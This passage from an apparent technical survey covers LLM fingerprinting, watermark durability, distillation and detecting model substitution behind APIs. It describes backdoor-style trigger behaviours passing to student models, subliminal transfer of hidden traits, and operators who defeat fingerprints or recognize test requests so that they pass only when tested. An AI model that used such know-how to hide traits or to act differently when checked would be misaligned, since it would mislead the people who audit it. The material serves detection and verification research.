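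REEF did less well in later tests. It detected only 63% of related pairs in LeaFBench at a 1% false-positive rate. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Ghost in the Transformer* that REEF gave Mistral 7B and the unrelated Yi-1.5 6B a similarity of 0.83, while one real descendant of Mistral 7B scored only 0.85. A threshold that works for Llama 2 could therefore wrongly identify unrelated models as descendants of Mistral.

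Wang, Ma and colleagues propose a method that compares models' weights using singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. They cite evidence that fine-tuning mainly affects the directions with small singular values and leaves the large singular values nearly unchanged. This helps explain why comparing weights can reveal a model's origin after its answers have changed.

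### How many secret answers remain

A weight watermark gives a tester a secret answer to look for, but further training can erase the watermark. To test this, Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked copies of Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. They counted a watermark as surviving if the secret answer was still the model's most likely reply. The table combines their results with those of Russinovich and colleagues, who measured how many rounds of questions a developer needs for a 99% chance of getting two different secret answers.

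| Mark | Later change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 uncommon but sensible answers | Alpaca | 77% survived |
| The same, added without precautions to protect performance | Alpaca | 97% survived |
| 1,024 random answers to English questions | Alpaca | 9% survived |
| The same, added without precautions | Alpaca | 40% survived |
| 8,192 uncommon but sensible answers | Alpaca | Over 60% survived |
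| 1,024 uncommon but sensible answers | Equal merge with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 61% survived |
| The same | Merge in which the marked model had a weight of 20% | 11% survived |
| Chain & Hash, random-token questions | Alpaca, then medical dialogues | 2 rounds needed |
| Chain & Hash, natural questions | Alpaca, then medical dialogues | 3 rounds needed |
| Chain & Hash | 8-bit quantization | Probability of the secret answers fell by less than 2.5% |

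A developer doesn't need every mark to survive. With 1,000 pairs and a threshold of half, a model that kept 77% of its marks would pass easily, and so would the equal merge, but the model that kept 11% would fail.

Part of the reason that some marks last longer is how much the new training data interferes with them. Suppose L is the model's error on a secret question and N is its error on the new data. A small training step of size η moves the weights in the direction that reduces N, which changes L by approximately

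ΔL ≈ −η ∇L · ∇N

where ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction in which an error grows fastest. If the two gradients are at right angles, the step has almost no effect on the mark. If they point in opposing directions, learning the new data makes the model worse at giving the secret answer.

Nasery and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MathInstruct, a set of math problems, erased fewer marks than fine-tuning on Alpaca, even with a similar number of examples. They suspect that math problems interfere less because they are less similar to the secret questions than Alpaca's examples are. The same reasoning could explain why more of the random answers survived when the questions were made of random tokens than when they were in ordinary English.

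A mark's initial strength also matters, since the marks that disappeared tended to be those whose secret answers had a lower probability before fine-tuning. Precautions that protect a model's ordinary performance keep its weights close to their original values, which leaves the marks weaker. This is why survival fell from 97% to 77% when Nasery and colleagues took these precautions. Sensible answers last longer than random ones, probably because the original model already gives them a higher probability.

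Russinovich and colleagues fine-tuned more heavily, with three passes through each dataset. The marks usually remained detectable, but some system prompts made them much harder to find. After training on Alpaca, one prompt raised the number of rounds needed for natural questions from 2 to 270. Neither natural nor random-token questions were always more durable. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, random-token questions needed up to 25 rounds after training on medical dialogues, while natural questions needed at most two.

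### Query tests designed to find a parent model

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, try to identify a model's parent without relying on a mark or access to the model's weights. They send the same random prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and several unrelated control models, and record the first token of each reply. They conclude that the suspect descends from the possible parent if its first tokens match that parent's significantly more often than they match any control's.

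Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two collections of models from Hugging Face, one with models of 1 to 4 billion weights and one with smaller models. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parents it named were correct, and it found the parents of 80% to 90% of the derived models. These results look much better than those of the query-only methods in LeaFBench, but the tasks differed. Nikolić and colleagues could choose the closest of several candidates, whereas LeaFBench applied one threshold to all pairs and included hidden system prompts.

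Using more prompts identified more parents but also produced more false accusations. A larger sample can detect weaker similarities, some of which come from similar training data. The choice of controls also matters, since two coding models may seem unusually close if all the controls are general-purpose. With only four randomly chosen controls, more than 90% of the parents named in the collection of smaller models were wrong.

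*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using the order of the parent model's training data. A palimpsest is a reused page that still shows traces of erased text. Language models similarly retain traces of old training examples, but the traces of recent ones are stronger. If a suspect model assigns higher probabilities to texts that appeared later in the parent's training, it was probably derived from the parent.

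The developer calculates ρ, the rank correlation between each text's position in training and its log-probability under the suspect model. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so an independently trained model should show no correlation, even if it learned from the same texts. The test statistic for n texts is

t = ρ√[(n − 2)/(1 − ρ²)]

With 100,000 texts, a correlation of 0.02 gives t ≈ 6.3, which would occur by chance about once in 8 billion tests. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and all but six had p-values of around one in 100 million or lower.

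The developer can publish its training data without weakening this test, and doesn't have to modify the model. But the developer needs a record of the training order, as well as the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to chosen texts. If a service returns only text, the developer has to estimate those probabilities from many replies.

### Passing one test and failing the other

Fine-tuning should change the result of an exact-identity test but not of a lineage test. The same answers can therefore help a developer confirm that a model was copied from theirs and alarm a customer who expected the unmodified model.

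Suppose an operator fine-tunes a model on customer-service conversations but claims to serve the original. A tester with a trusted copy of the original sends 1,000 random prompts at temperature 0 and counts how often the first tokens match.

| Models compared | Matching first tokens |
|---|---|
| Service and the most similar unrelated model | 410 of 1,000 |
| Service and the trusted copy | 620 of 1,000 |
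| Trusted copy and a second run of the same copy | 970 of 1,000 |

To compare two match rates a and b over T prompts, the tester can use

z = (a − b) / √[2p(1 − p)/T]

where p is the average of a and b. For the lineage test, the tester asks whether the service matches the trusted copy more often than it matches the unrelated model. The result is z ≈ 9.4, which is strong evidence that the service's model descends from the original. For exact identity, the tester asks whether the service matches the copy less often than the copy matches itself. Here z ≈ 19.4, so the service fails.

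A more lightly fine-tuned model could pass both tests. If the service matched the copy on 960 prompts, the exact-identity test would give z ≈ 1.2, which is not significant at the 5% level. The tester would need about 4,200 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Fewer would be enough if the prompts were more sensitive to changes in the weights.

Durable marks are even less useful for confirming that a model is exactly the original. If a fine-tuned model has a 77% chance of keeping each of ten marks, and the tester requires only two correct answers, it would pass more than 99.99% of the time. The original would pass about as often, so a pass is almost no evidence of whether the model was fine-tuned.

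Counting all the surviving marks would provide more information, but the count can fall even when the weights haven't changed. Nasery and colleagues found that adding instructions around the question reduced the share of correct secret answers from 99% to 55%. When they included system prompts in the training that added the marks, the share stayed above 98%. A tester checking exact identity would want a mark that survives changes to the system prompt but breaks when the weights change.

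### Marks that are meant to break

*Fragile Neural Network Watermarking with Trigger Image Set* (2021) describes a fragile mark for image classifiers. Like the durable marks of Adi and colleagues, it uses secret images with assigned labels, but the training makes these labels easy to disturb. Wrong answers on these images therefore suggest that someone has fine-tuned the classifier.

He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, detect changes without adding a mark. They look for inputs, called sensitive samples, whose outputs respond strongly to small changes in the weights. If f(W, x) is the classifier's output for input x and weights W, a small change ΔW alters the output by approximately

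Δf ≈ Σ (∂f/∂wᵢ) Δwᵢ

The tester doesn't know in advance which weights someone might change, so the method searches for an input that maximizes

S(x) = Σ (∂f/∂wᵢ)²

If the changes to the weights are independent and random with variance σ², the average squared change in the output is σ²S(x). An input with an S(x) 100 times higher therefore shifts the output about ten times as far. The tester starts with an ordinary image, adjusts its pixels to raise S(x), and records the original classifier's output, then later compares it with the service's output for the same image. He, Zhang and Lee reported detecting more than 99% of the changes they tested with fewer than ten queries.

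This works well for classifiers because they can return detailed numerical scores and normally give the same output for the same image. Language models are harder to test this way because a service may return only text, which stays the same unless the change in the weights is large enough to alter a token. The tester also can't adjust words as gradually as pixels.

The closest equivalent for language models is the near-tie test by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, which also uses inputs whose outputs can change when the weights change slightly. It detected fine-tuning in small models from their text output alone, but the researchers used it to track one service over time, not to compare a service with a trusted copy.

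## What happens to a fingerprint when one model is trained on another's answers?

Fine-tuning, merging and quantization all start from the original weights, but distillation copies none of them. A developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The training adjusts the student's weights to increase

Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is the teacher's answer and p is the student's probability of giving that answer. The teacher's weights don't appear in the formula, so a fingerprint or mark can reach the student only if it affects the answers.

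The student usually starts from an existing model, and its weights still show which one. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares models' internal attention patterns. Its tests included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek trained on answers from its R1 model. This student and three others each had a similarity of at least 0.987 to the model it started from. A tester who can read the weights would trace the DeepSeek student to Qwen, but one who sees only its answers might trace it to R1.

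After distillation, a developer who looks for a mark may therefore fail to recognize a student of its model, and a tester who relies on a model's habits may mistake a student for its teacher.

### Why secret answers get lost

A watermark made of secret questions changes a model's answers to those questions and little else. Someone who trains a second model on its answers doesn't know the secret questions and probably won't ask them. If the watermarked model answers everything else as it would have without the watermark, the training data are the same either way, and the second model can't learn the watermark.

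Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested a hidden behavior of this kind by training two teachers, Qwen3 1.7B and a Gemma model with 4 billion weights, to refuse any request that contained a trigger. The most effective trigger was a set of common words, "name", "difference" and "many". The teachers refused 99% and 100% of requests with this trigger. Four students, trained on the teachers' answers to ordinary instructions, refused 1.1% on average, compared with 0.75% before the training. The mark had a better chance of passing to the students than most secret questions would, because the trigger words often appeared in the training data.

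However, students that learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token instead of its text refused 57.5% of triggered requests on average, and one refused 85.5%. A likely reason is that a single trigger word slightly raises the teacher's probability of refusing. If that probability rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the full probabilities would always show the increase, but a few sampled answers would almost never show it. A competitor who distills a commercial service usually gets only text.

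Broader changes to a teacher may transfer to a student more easily. Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, then trained students on number sequences those teachers wrote. The students' average score rose from 26.3% to 29.4%. This is weak evidence, because one student gained 3.5 points from a GPQA-trained teacher and 2.0 points from an ordinary one, a difference of only three questions. On ARC-Challenge, a science test for schoolchildren, the same student gained 6.3 points from a teacher trained on the test's practice questions and lost 2.6 points with an ordinary teacher. The Gemma students' ARC scores barely changed.

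### Watermarked text leaves a trace

A text watermark affects every answer, so it appears throughout a student model's training data. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, call text radioactive if training on it leaves a detectable trace in a model. They used Llama 2 7B to generate 100,000 instructions with answers, added a red-green watermark, and then fine-tuned the older Llama 1 7B on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked text.

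The trace is hard to find in the student's ordinary answers. In this watermark, the two preceding tokens determine which tokens are green, and the green lists for different pairs are unrelated. The student can therefore learn to prefer green tokens only after pairs that appeared in its training data. Sander and colleagues asked the student questions like those the teacher had written and scored only the tokens that followed pairs common in the teacher's text.

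The test also skipped token combinations that were repeated or had appeared in the prompt, since a model can copy watermarked text from its prompt. Without these precautions, the test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for a model that had never trained on watermarked text.

The table shows the smallest share of watermarked training text at which the p-value fell below 1 in 100,000. The query-only tests needed about 10,000 queries.

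| Access to the student | Does the tester have the answers used in training? | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | 1% |
| Weights | No | 5% |
| Queries only | Yes | 1% |
| Queries only | No | 10% |

The trace was weaker when the watermark's green list depended on more preceding tokens. When all the training text was watermarked, the typical p-value in a smaller query-only test was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. Longer contexts recur less often, so the student has fewer chances to learn which tokens the watermark makes more likely after each one. Further training on human-written text weakened the trace but didn't remove it. With 10% watermarked data and access to the weights, this training raised the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

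### How the trace grows with the share of teacher text

Suppose half of all tokens are green, and a student trained only on the teacher's text picks green tokens 54% of the time in the contexts that the tester scores. If a share ρ of its training data comes from the teacher and the rest is unmarked text with similar contexts, a student that fits the mixture well will pick green tokens with probability

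g = ρ × 0.54 + (1 − ρ) × 0.50 = 0.50 + 0.04ρ

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a cautious p-value for such a test:

p = exp[−2n(g − γ)²]

where n is the number of tokens scored, each after a different context, and γ is the green share expected without a watermark, here 0.5. The table assumes that the observed green share equals its expected value.

| Teacher's share of the training data | Green tokens | p-value from 10,000 tokens | Tokens needed for p = 0.00001 |
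|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54% | about 10⁻¹⁴ | 3,600 |
| 50% | 52% | 0.0003 | 14,400 |
| 25% | 51% | 0.14 | 58,000 |
| 10% | 50.4% | 0.73 | 360,000 |
| 1% | 50.04% | nearly 1 | 36 million |

Halving the teacher's share halves the excess of green tokens, so the tester needs four times as many tokens to detect it. The formula overstates the p-value somewhat, and an ordinary z test would give about 0.02 for the 25% row. A tester who has the teacher's original answers can also detect the preference more easily by scoring only contexts from those answers, where other text dilutes it less. This helps explain how Sander and colleagues detected a share of 1%.

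### Students that write watermarked text themselves

With enough training, a student can reproduce a watermark strongly enough for a tester to find it in a single passage. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, trained Llama 2 7B on 640,000 watermarked passages, then had it write 200-token passages. When the green list never changed, the student's median p-value was about 10⁻¹⁵, nearly the same as the teacher's. The student's median p-value was about 10⁻⁶ when the list depended on one preceding token and 0.1 when it depended on two. In a related experiment, models that had learned watermarks lost them after fine-tuning on ordinary text.

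A learned watermark can also cause harmful text to be attributed to the wrong model. Gu and colleagues trained Alpaca 7B on watermarked answers from the chat version of Llama 2 7B, leaving out its refusals. On a set of harmful questions, the teacher never gave a harmful answer, but the student did 71% of the time. The watermark test gave those harmful answers a median p-value of 0.002, so a detector would often attribute them to the teacher. They conclude that nobody should use a text watermark to blame a specific model.

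### Marks designed to survive distillation

A developer who expects others to distill its model can choose a mark that students learn easily. The usual red-green method adds the same amount to the score of every green token, including tokens that a student would almost never use. Xu, Robey and colleagues instead use a small stand-in for the student to decide how much to change each token's score. The change is proportional to

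q(1 − L) for a green token and −qL for a red one

where q is the stand-in's probability for that token and L is its total probability for all green tokens. If L is 0.5, a green token with a probability of 0.4 gets 0.2, while one with a probability of 0.01 gets only 0.005. The method therefore concentrates on tokens that the student is likely to produce.

The test used a 7-billion-weight teacher and students less than half its size. When the teacher was equally accurate on school math problems with either mark, the p-value was 0.01 for the new mark and 0.09 for the ordinary one. A p-value of 0.01 would still be weak grounds for accusing a competitor, especially if the developer checks many suspects. A stronger mark gives better evidence but makes the teacher's answers worse.

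Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, improved the detector instead of the mark. Their method has four steps:

1. The developer collects answers from the suspect model. It also generates answers from the teacher with its real watermark key and with many decoy keys that it has never used in its service.
2. For each set of answers, a small separate model calculates a gradient, the change to its own weights that would make those answers more likely.
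3. The developer removes the parts of these gradients that are common among unmarked models.
4. The developer checks how closely the suspect's gradient matches the gradient for each key. If M is the number of decoys and b of them match at least as closely as the real key, the p-value is (1 + b)/(M + 1).

With 999 decoys, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 student models trained on a teacher's mathematical reasoning. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their method detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token, compared with 29% for the method of Sander and colleagues. When the watermark depended on three tokens, the two methods detected 45% and 1.3%. The trace was still detectable after quantization and reinforcement learning, but further training on unmarked text could hide it from a tester who could only query the model.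 These methods already have a practical use, because Anthropic watermarks text from the Claude models it has released since August 2026.

Watermarking doesn't have to make a teacher model's answers less useful for training. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that three kinds of watermark passed to student models, whose math scores still rose by 10 to 15 points. Testing for the watermarks required access to the students' weights.

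A weight watermark can also survive distillation if it affects ordinary text. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a mark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many smaller networks called experts. In a marked model, certain experts favor green tokens. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, which has no separate experts, on 40,000 texts from a marked model, and it learned the same preference. The test flagged students of an unmarked teacher slightly more often than the intended 1%, so a developer should check such students before setting a threshold.

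A student model may pick up a teacher's fingerprint without training on the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), students that learned only from a teacher's scores of answers still picked up a mark, which showed in the form of their answers and the way they solved problems.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's preference from text unrelated to that preference, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a version in which a prompt tells the teacher that it is obsessed with cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student trained on those numbers sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal.

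The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose both start from the same model, and learning the preference changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, a small step of size η changes the student's weights by about ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

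Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, so even training on numbers tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's moved. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the argument no longer holds.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much it matters that teacher and student share a starting point. They trained many small Pythia models on number sequences from teachers with an added preference for one animal. They counted the preference as transferred if the student gave that animal a higher probability than did every comparison student whose teacher had no added preference.

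| What teacher and student have in common | Students with a transferred preference | Median rise in probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

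Transfer therefore doesn't require the two models to share a starting point, though it is much weaker when they don't. Part of the signal is how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

Researchers disagree about how the student model picks up its teacher's traits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student mainly learns a single direction in its internal activations. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the signal lies in a few tokens that would differ between teachers with different traits. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights,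 but Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all the weights.

Two models from one base could come to share favorite colors, animals and numbers through training data that never mentions them, which could affect tests like Bruckner's that compare these preferences. But the experiments used teacher models that were deliberately given strong preferences, so they don't show how often this happens with a model's ordinary habits.

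### When a student looks like its teacher

A student can also inherit its teacher's writing style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, then trained two copies of Qwen2.5 7B, one on each model's answers. A classifier told the two Qwen copies apart 98.9% of the time. Both copies started with the same weights, so the difference came from their teachers.

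Sun and colleagues then left one model at a time out of the classifier's training and had it classify that model's answers. With Grok left out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. This doesn't prove that Grok learned from ChatGPT, since both could have learned from a third model.

The classifier also attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers and 76.0% of DeepSeek's to Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a large amount of AI-generated text. If some of that text came from ChatGPT, the classifier was mistaking ChatGPT's answers for those of a model trained partly on its output.

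*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) shows DeepSeek-V3 calling itself ChatGPT. The model's answers were also unusually hard to distinguish from GPT-4o's. Training on web text that contained ChatGPT's answers could explain both findings without deliberate distillation.

### Finding out who the teacher was

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify a student model's teacher from the student's answers alone. They trained GPT-2, a small older model, on answers from one of five teachers. Measures of text similarity had an AUC of about 0.52, barely better than guessing. A classifier that used sequences of four parts of speech, such as article, adjective, noun, verb, did better. It identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

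The result is much better when the tester has an earlier version of the student. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, score each possible teacher by

log p(y | x) under the student − log p(y | x) under the earlier version

averaged over the tokens of that teacher's answers. Suppose the student's average log-probability is −0.8 for teacher A's answers and −0.6 for teacher B's. B seems the better match. But if the earlier version gave −1.1 and −0.65, the student has improved by 0.3 on A's answers and only 0.05 on B's, which suggests that it learned from A.

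This method identified the right teacher for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues trained, while using the student's log-probabilities alone identified it for only two. It worked after as few as 32 training examples. It also identified DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from R1, but for none when the researchers left out R1's reasoning and used only its final answers. Many commercial services hide that reasoning, and few return the log-probabilities that the method needs.

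Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher is harder. Rawat and colleagues removed the true teacher from the list and set the threshold using only students of other teachers. The method then wrongly named one of the remaining candidates for five of the 19 students.

### What a match in style can show

Suppose a style test accepts the claimed model 95% of the time, a student model trained on its answers 80% of the time and an unrelated model 2% of the time. If a service passes, the odds that it runs the claimed model rather than an unrelated one rise by a factor of about 48, but the odds that it runs the claimed model rather than the student rise by a factor of only about 1.2. More questions of the same kind may not help separate the claimed model from the student, because the student could have learned the same habits on all such questions.

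A tester with a trusted copy of the model can follow up with an equality test, since a student is unlikely to reproduce its teacher's probabilities exactly. A developer can instead check for secret answers, because these seldom survive distillation from text. If a service matches the developer's model in style and gives the secret answers, its weights probably descend from the marked model, provided the secret hasn't leaked. If the style matches but the secret answers are missing, the service may be running a student, although fine-tuning or a system prompt could also have suppressed those answers.

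## How far do the tests hold when the operator sets out to pass them?

Fine-tuning and distillation can mislead a test unintentionally. An operator who is trying to pass poses a harder problem, and most of the accuracy figures so far come from experiments that didn't include such an operator. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) defeated ten published fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) found that a provider could tune a cheaper model to pass query-only tests.

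When an operator is trying to pass the test, how much a pass means depends on how many requests the tester sends, whether the reference answers come from the same conditions as the operator's, and whether the operator can recognize a test.

### When a substitute answers only some requests

Suppose a substitute answers a share r of all requests, picked at random. The chance that the claimed model answers all n of a tester's requests is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the chance that the substitute answers at least one is

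1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 0.01 and n = 300, this is 95%. As a rule of thumb, a tester needs about 3/r requests to reach 95%.

The tester also has to notice the substitute's reply, which may look perfectly normal. Two models asked for the capital of France will both say "Paris", and even on an open question the substitute may write something the claimed model could have written. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* accounts for this with a second quantity, q, the chance that a reply from the substitute stands out. The chance of seeing at least one such reply is then

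1 − (1 − rq)ⁿ

If one in ten of the substitute's replies stands out, the same 300 requests reveal it only 26% of the time. The tester would need about 3,000 requests to reach 95%.

Even that is optimistic, because the claimed model's own replies sometimes stand out too. Suppose 1% of them do. In 300 requests, an honest service would then average 3 such replies, and a service that sends 1% of requests to the substitute would average 3.27. Telling them apart with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate would take about 78,000 requests. If the substitute answered 10% of requests, about 960 would be enough. If r is the substitute's share of requests, the number needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/r when honest replies almost never stand out, and to 1/r² when they often do.

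*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* asks for random numbers, where models have strong and different biases, to keep honest replies from standing out. For the median pair of commercial models that the method could tell apart, reaching an AUC of 0.95 took about 8 requests when the substitute answered 40% of them, 16 at 20%, 32 at 10% and 64 at 5%. In a stricter test with a threshold fixed in advance, the method used 80 requests and detected a substitute answering 30% of them 85% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. The 85% is an average over 218 of 272 pairs. The other 54 were too hard to distinguish, and they include close relatives, which are likely substitutes.

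A tester who knows how often each model's replies stand out can also estimate the share. If a is the rate for the claimed model and f is the rate in the service's replies, then

r ≈ (f − a) / (q − a)

For example, if a is 2%, q is 60% and f is 8%, the substitute answers about 10% of requests. If the tester doesn't know which substitute to expect, setting q to 100% gives a lower limit on that share, here about 6%.

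### Counting surprising replies

*API-TAIL* looks for the same kind of evidence in replies to ordinary requests. Honest settings such as temperature usually shift all of a service's replies together, whereas a substitute that answers a few requests adds a few replies that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. The test separates these two effects in four steps:

1. The tester sends each prompt once and runs the claimed model over the replies, to see what probability it would have given to every possible token at every position.
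2. For each reply, the tester calculates

   z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

   where sₜ is the surprisal of the token at position t (minus the logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the average surprisal that the claimed model's own choices would have there, and σₜ² is the variance.
3. The tester recalculates the scores at many temperatures and keeps the one at which they add up to nearly zero.
4. The tester counts the replies with a score above 3. The service fails if the count exceeds a threshold, which the tester sets by simulating honest services in 16 to 19 configurations and taking the highest of their 95th percentiles.

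Suppose a reply involves 20 choices between two tokens, and each time the claimed model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. The model would pick the less likely token four times on average, so a reply containing four less likely tokens scores 0. A reply containing ten scores about 3.4, which counts as surprising.

When the researchers left out the third step and fixed the temperature at 1, the test lost all power against a 10% share in three of its four settings. When they left the configurations that penalize repetition off the list of honest ones, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service 27% of the time on short replies.

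The researchers collected replies from 26 ordinary services offering Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, and the full test flagged each service at most 6.9% of the time. They then mixed in replies from substitutes at random. The table shows how often the test detected the substitute. Short replies had up to 30 tokens. Long replies had up to 400 and used each provider's default settings.

| Substitute | Replies | 10% share, 200 requests | 10% share, 400 requests | 25% share, 200 requests | 25% share, 400 requests |
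|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | Short | 33% | 62% | 73% | 96% |
| The same | Long | 69% | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | Short | 42% | 71% | 78% | 98% |
| The same | Long | 0% | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Short | 73% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| The same | Long | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Short | 83% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
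| The same | Long | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Either | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, in place of Gemma-4-31B | Short | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same | Long | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Qwen3.6-27B is the previous release of the claimed Qwen model. When the long replies came from its developer's platform, the test almost always failed to detect it, whatever the share and the number of requests. When they came from another provider, the test usually detected it. Both providers served the same release, so the difference probably lies in how they served it. The test counts only replies that are more surprising than expected, so it may miss a substitute whose tokens are also likely under the claimed model.

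The test also provides little information about quantization, since it almost never flagged three services that ran 4-bit copies of Qwen3.8-27B. But in 79% of tests with short replies and 99% of tests with long ones, it flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt.

One test of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API fees and took two to eight minutes of GPU time. The detection rates apply only if the operator chooses at random which requests go to the substitute model.

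### Replies depend on the conversation so far

Most tests send single questions in new conversations. Real conversations are often longer, and each reply depends on everything before it. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that models drift toward the style of earlier replies in a conversation, even when another model wrote them. Reference replies collected in new conversations can therefore be the wrong standard for judging replies in a long one.

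Tian measured the resulting false alarms by testing nine models against their own answers. Tian set the thresholds using new conversations and asked the test questions in the fifth turn (a user message and its reply) of longer ones. Questions about random numbers wrongly flagged Gemma-3-27B in every long conversation, MiniMax M3 in 53%, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 34%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 28% and Qwen3-32B in 24%. When asked for a random digit, Gemma answered 3 in 94% of new conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones.

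Other tests had the same problem. LLMmap's questions wrongly flagged 35% to 100% of long conversations, partly because the answers began to refer to earlier parts of the conversation. The MMD test rejected each of the nine honest models in at least 55% of trials. Knowledge-boundary questions were much more accurate. In Tian's smaller version of KBF, they flagged honest models 3% of the time and substitutes 97%.

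Tian's solution is a test called Lineup, which gives the reference the same history. At each turn, the tester sends the whole conversation so far to the claimed model's official service several times. A classifier then scores how much each answer resembles the claimed model's writing, and the tester ranks the suspect service's reply among the reference answers. With m reference answers and no ties, the rank becomes

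u = (L + V) / (m + 1)

where L is the number of reference answers with a lower score and V is a random number between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the claimed model with the same settings, its reply and the reference answers come from the same distribution. Its reply is then equally likely to take any rank, so u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. This holds whatever the conversation contains, because all the answers respond to the same conversation. A reply from a substitute model tends to rank low.

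One turn is rarely enough. With four reference answers, a reply that always ranks last still gives a u below 0.05 only a quarter of the time. The tester therefore adds up the evidence from several turns:

X = −2 Σ ln u

Over four turns, an honest service scores above 15.5 in only 5% of tests. A service with u = 0.1 at every turn would score 18.4 and fail.

Tian tried this on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with three possible substitutes for each. After four turns, Lineup wrongly flagged 5.6% of 160 honest conversations and detected 81% of 240 conversations with a substitute. It caught GPT-6 Luna in place of Sol 97% of the time and Haiku in place of Sonnet 78%, but MiniMax M3 in place of Sol only 57%. In an analysis Tian hadn't planned in advance, replacing the rank with an MMD on text embeddings caught every substitute at about the same false-positive rate as before. A four-turn test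 cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol.

Partial substitution weakens Lineup as well. In experiments with open models, Lineup used eight turns and eight reference answers per turn. It detected every substitute that wrote all the replies, about 79% of those that wrote half and about 35% of those that wrote a quarter.

The reference answers also have to be recent. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days after the service's replies, and three of 24 honest conversations failed the test. Lineup suits a reseller's customer who trusts the vendor's own service, but not someone who doubts the vendor.

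### When the operator can recognize a test

All these calculations assume that the share r is the same for the tester's requests as for everyone else's. Zhu and colleagues define the problem without that assumption, letting the share depend on the prompt and on earlier requests. A tester then measures only the share among test requests. If the operator can tell those from ordinary requests, it can pass a thousand tests and still use a substitute for everything else. Sending more test requests doesn't help, because they provide no information about the ordinary ones.

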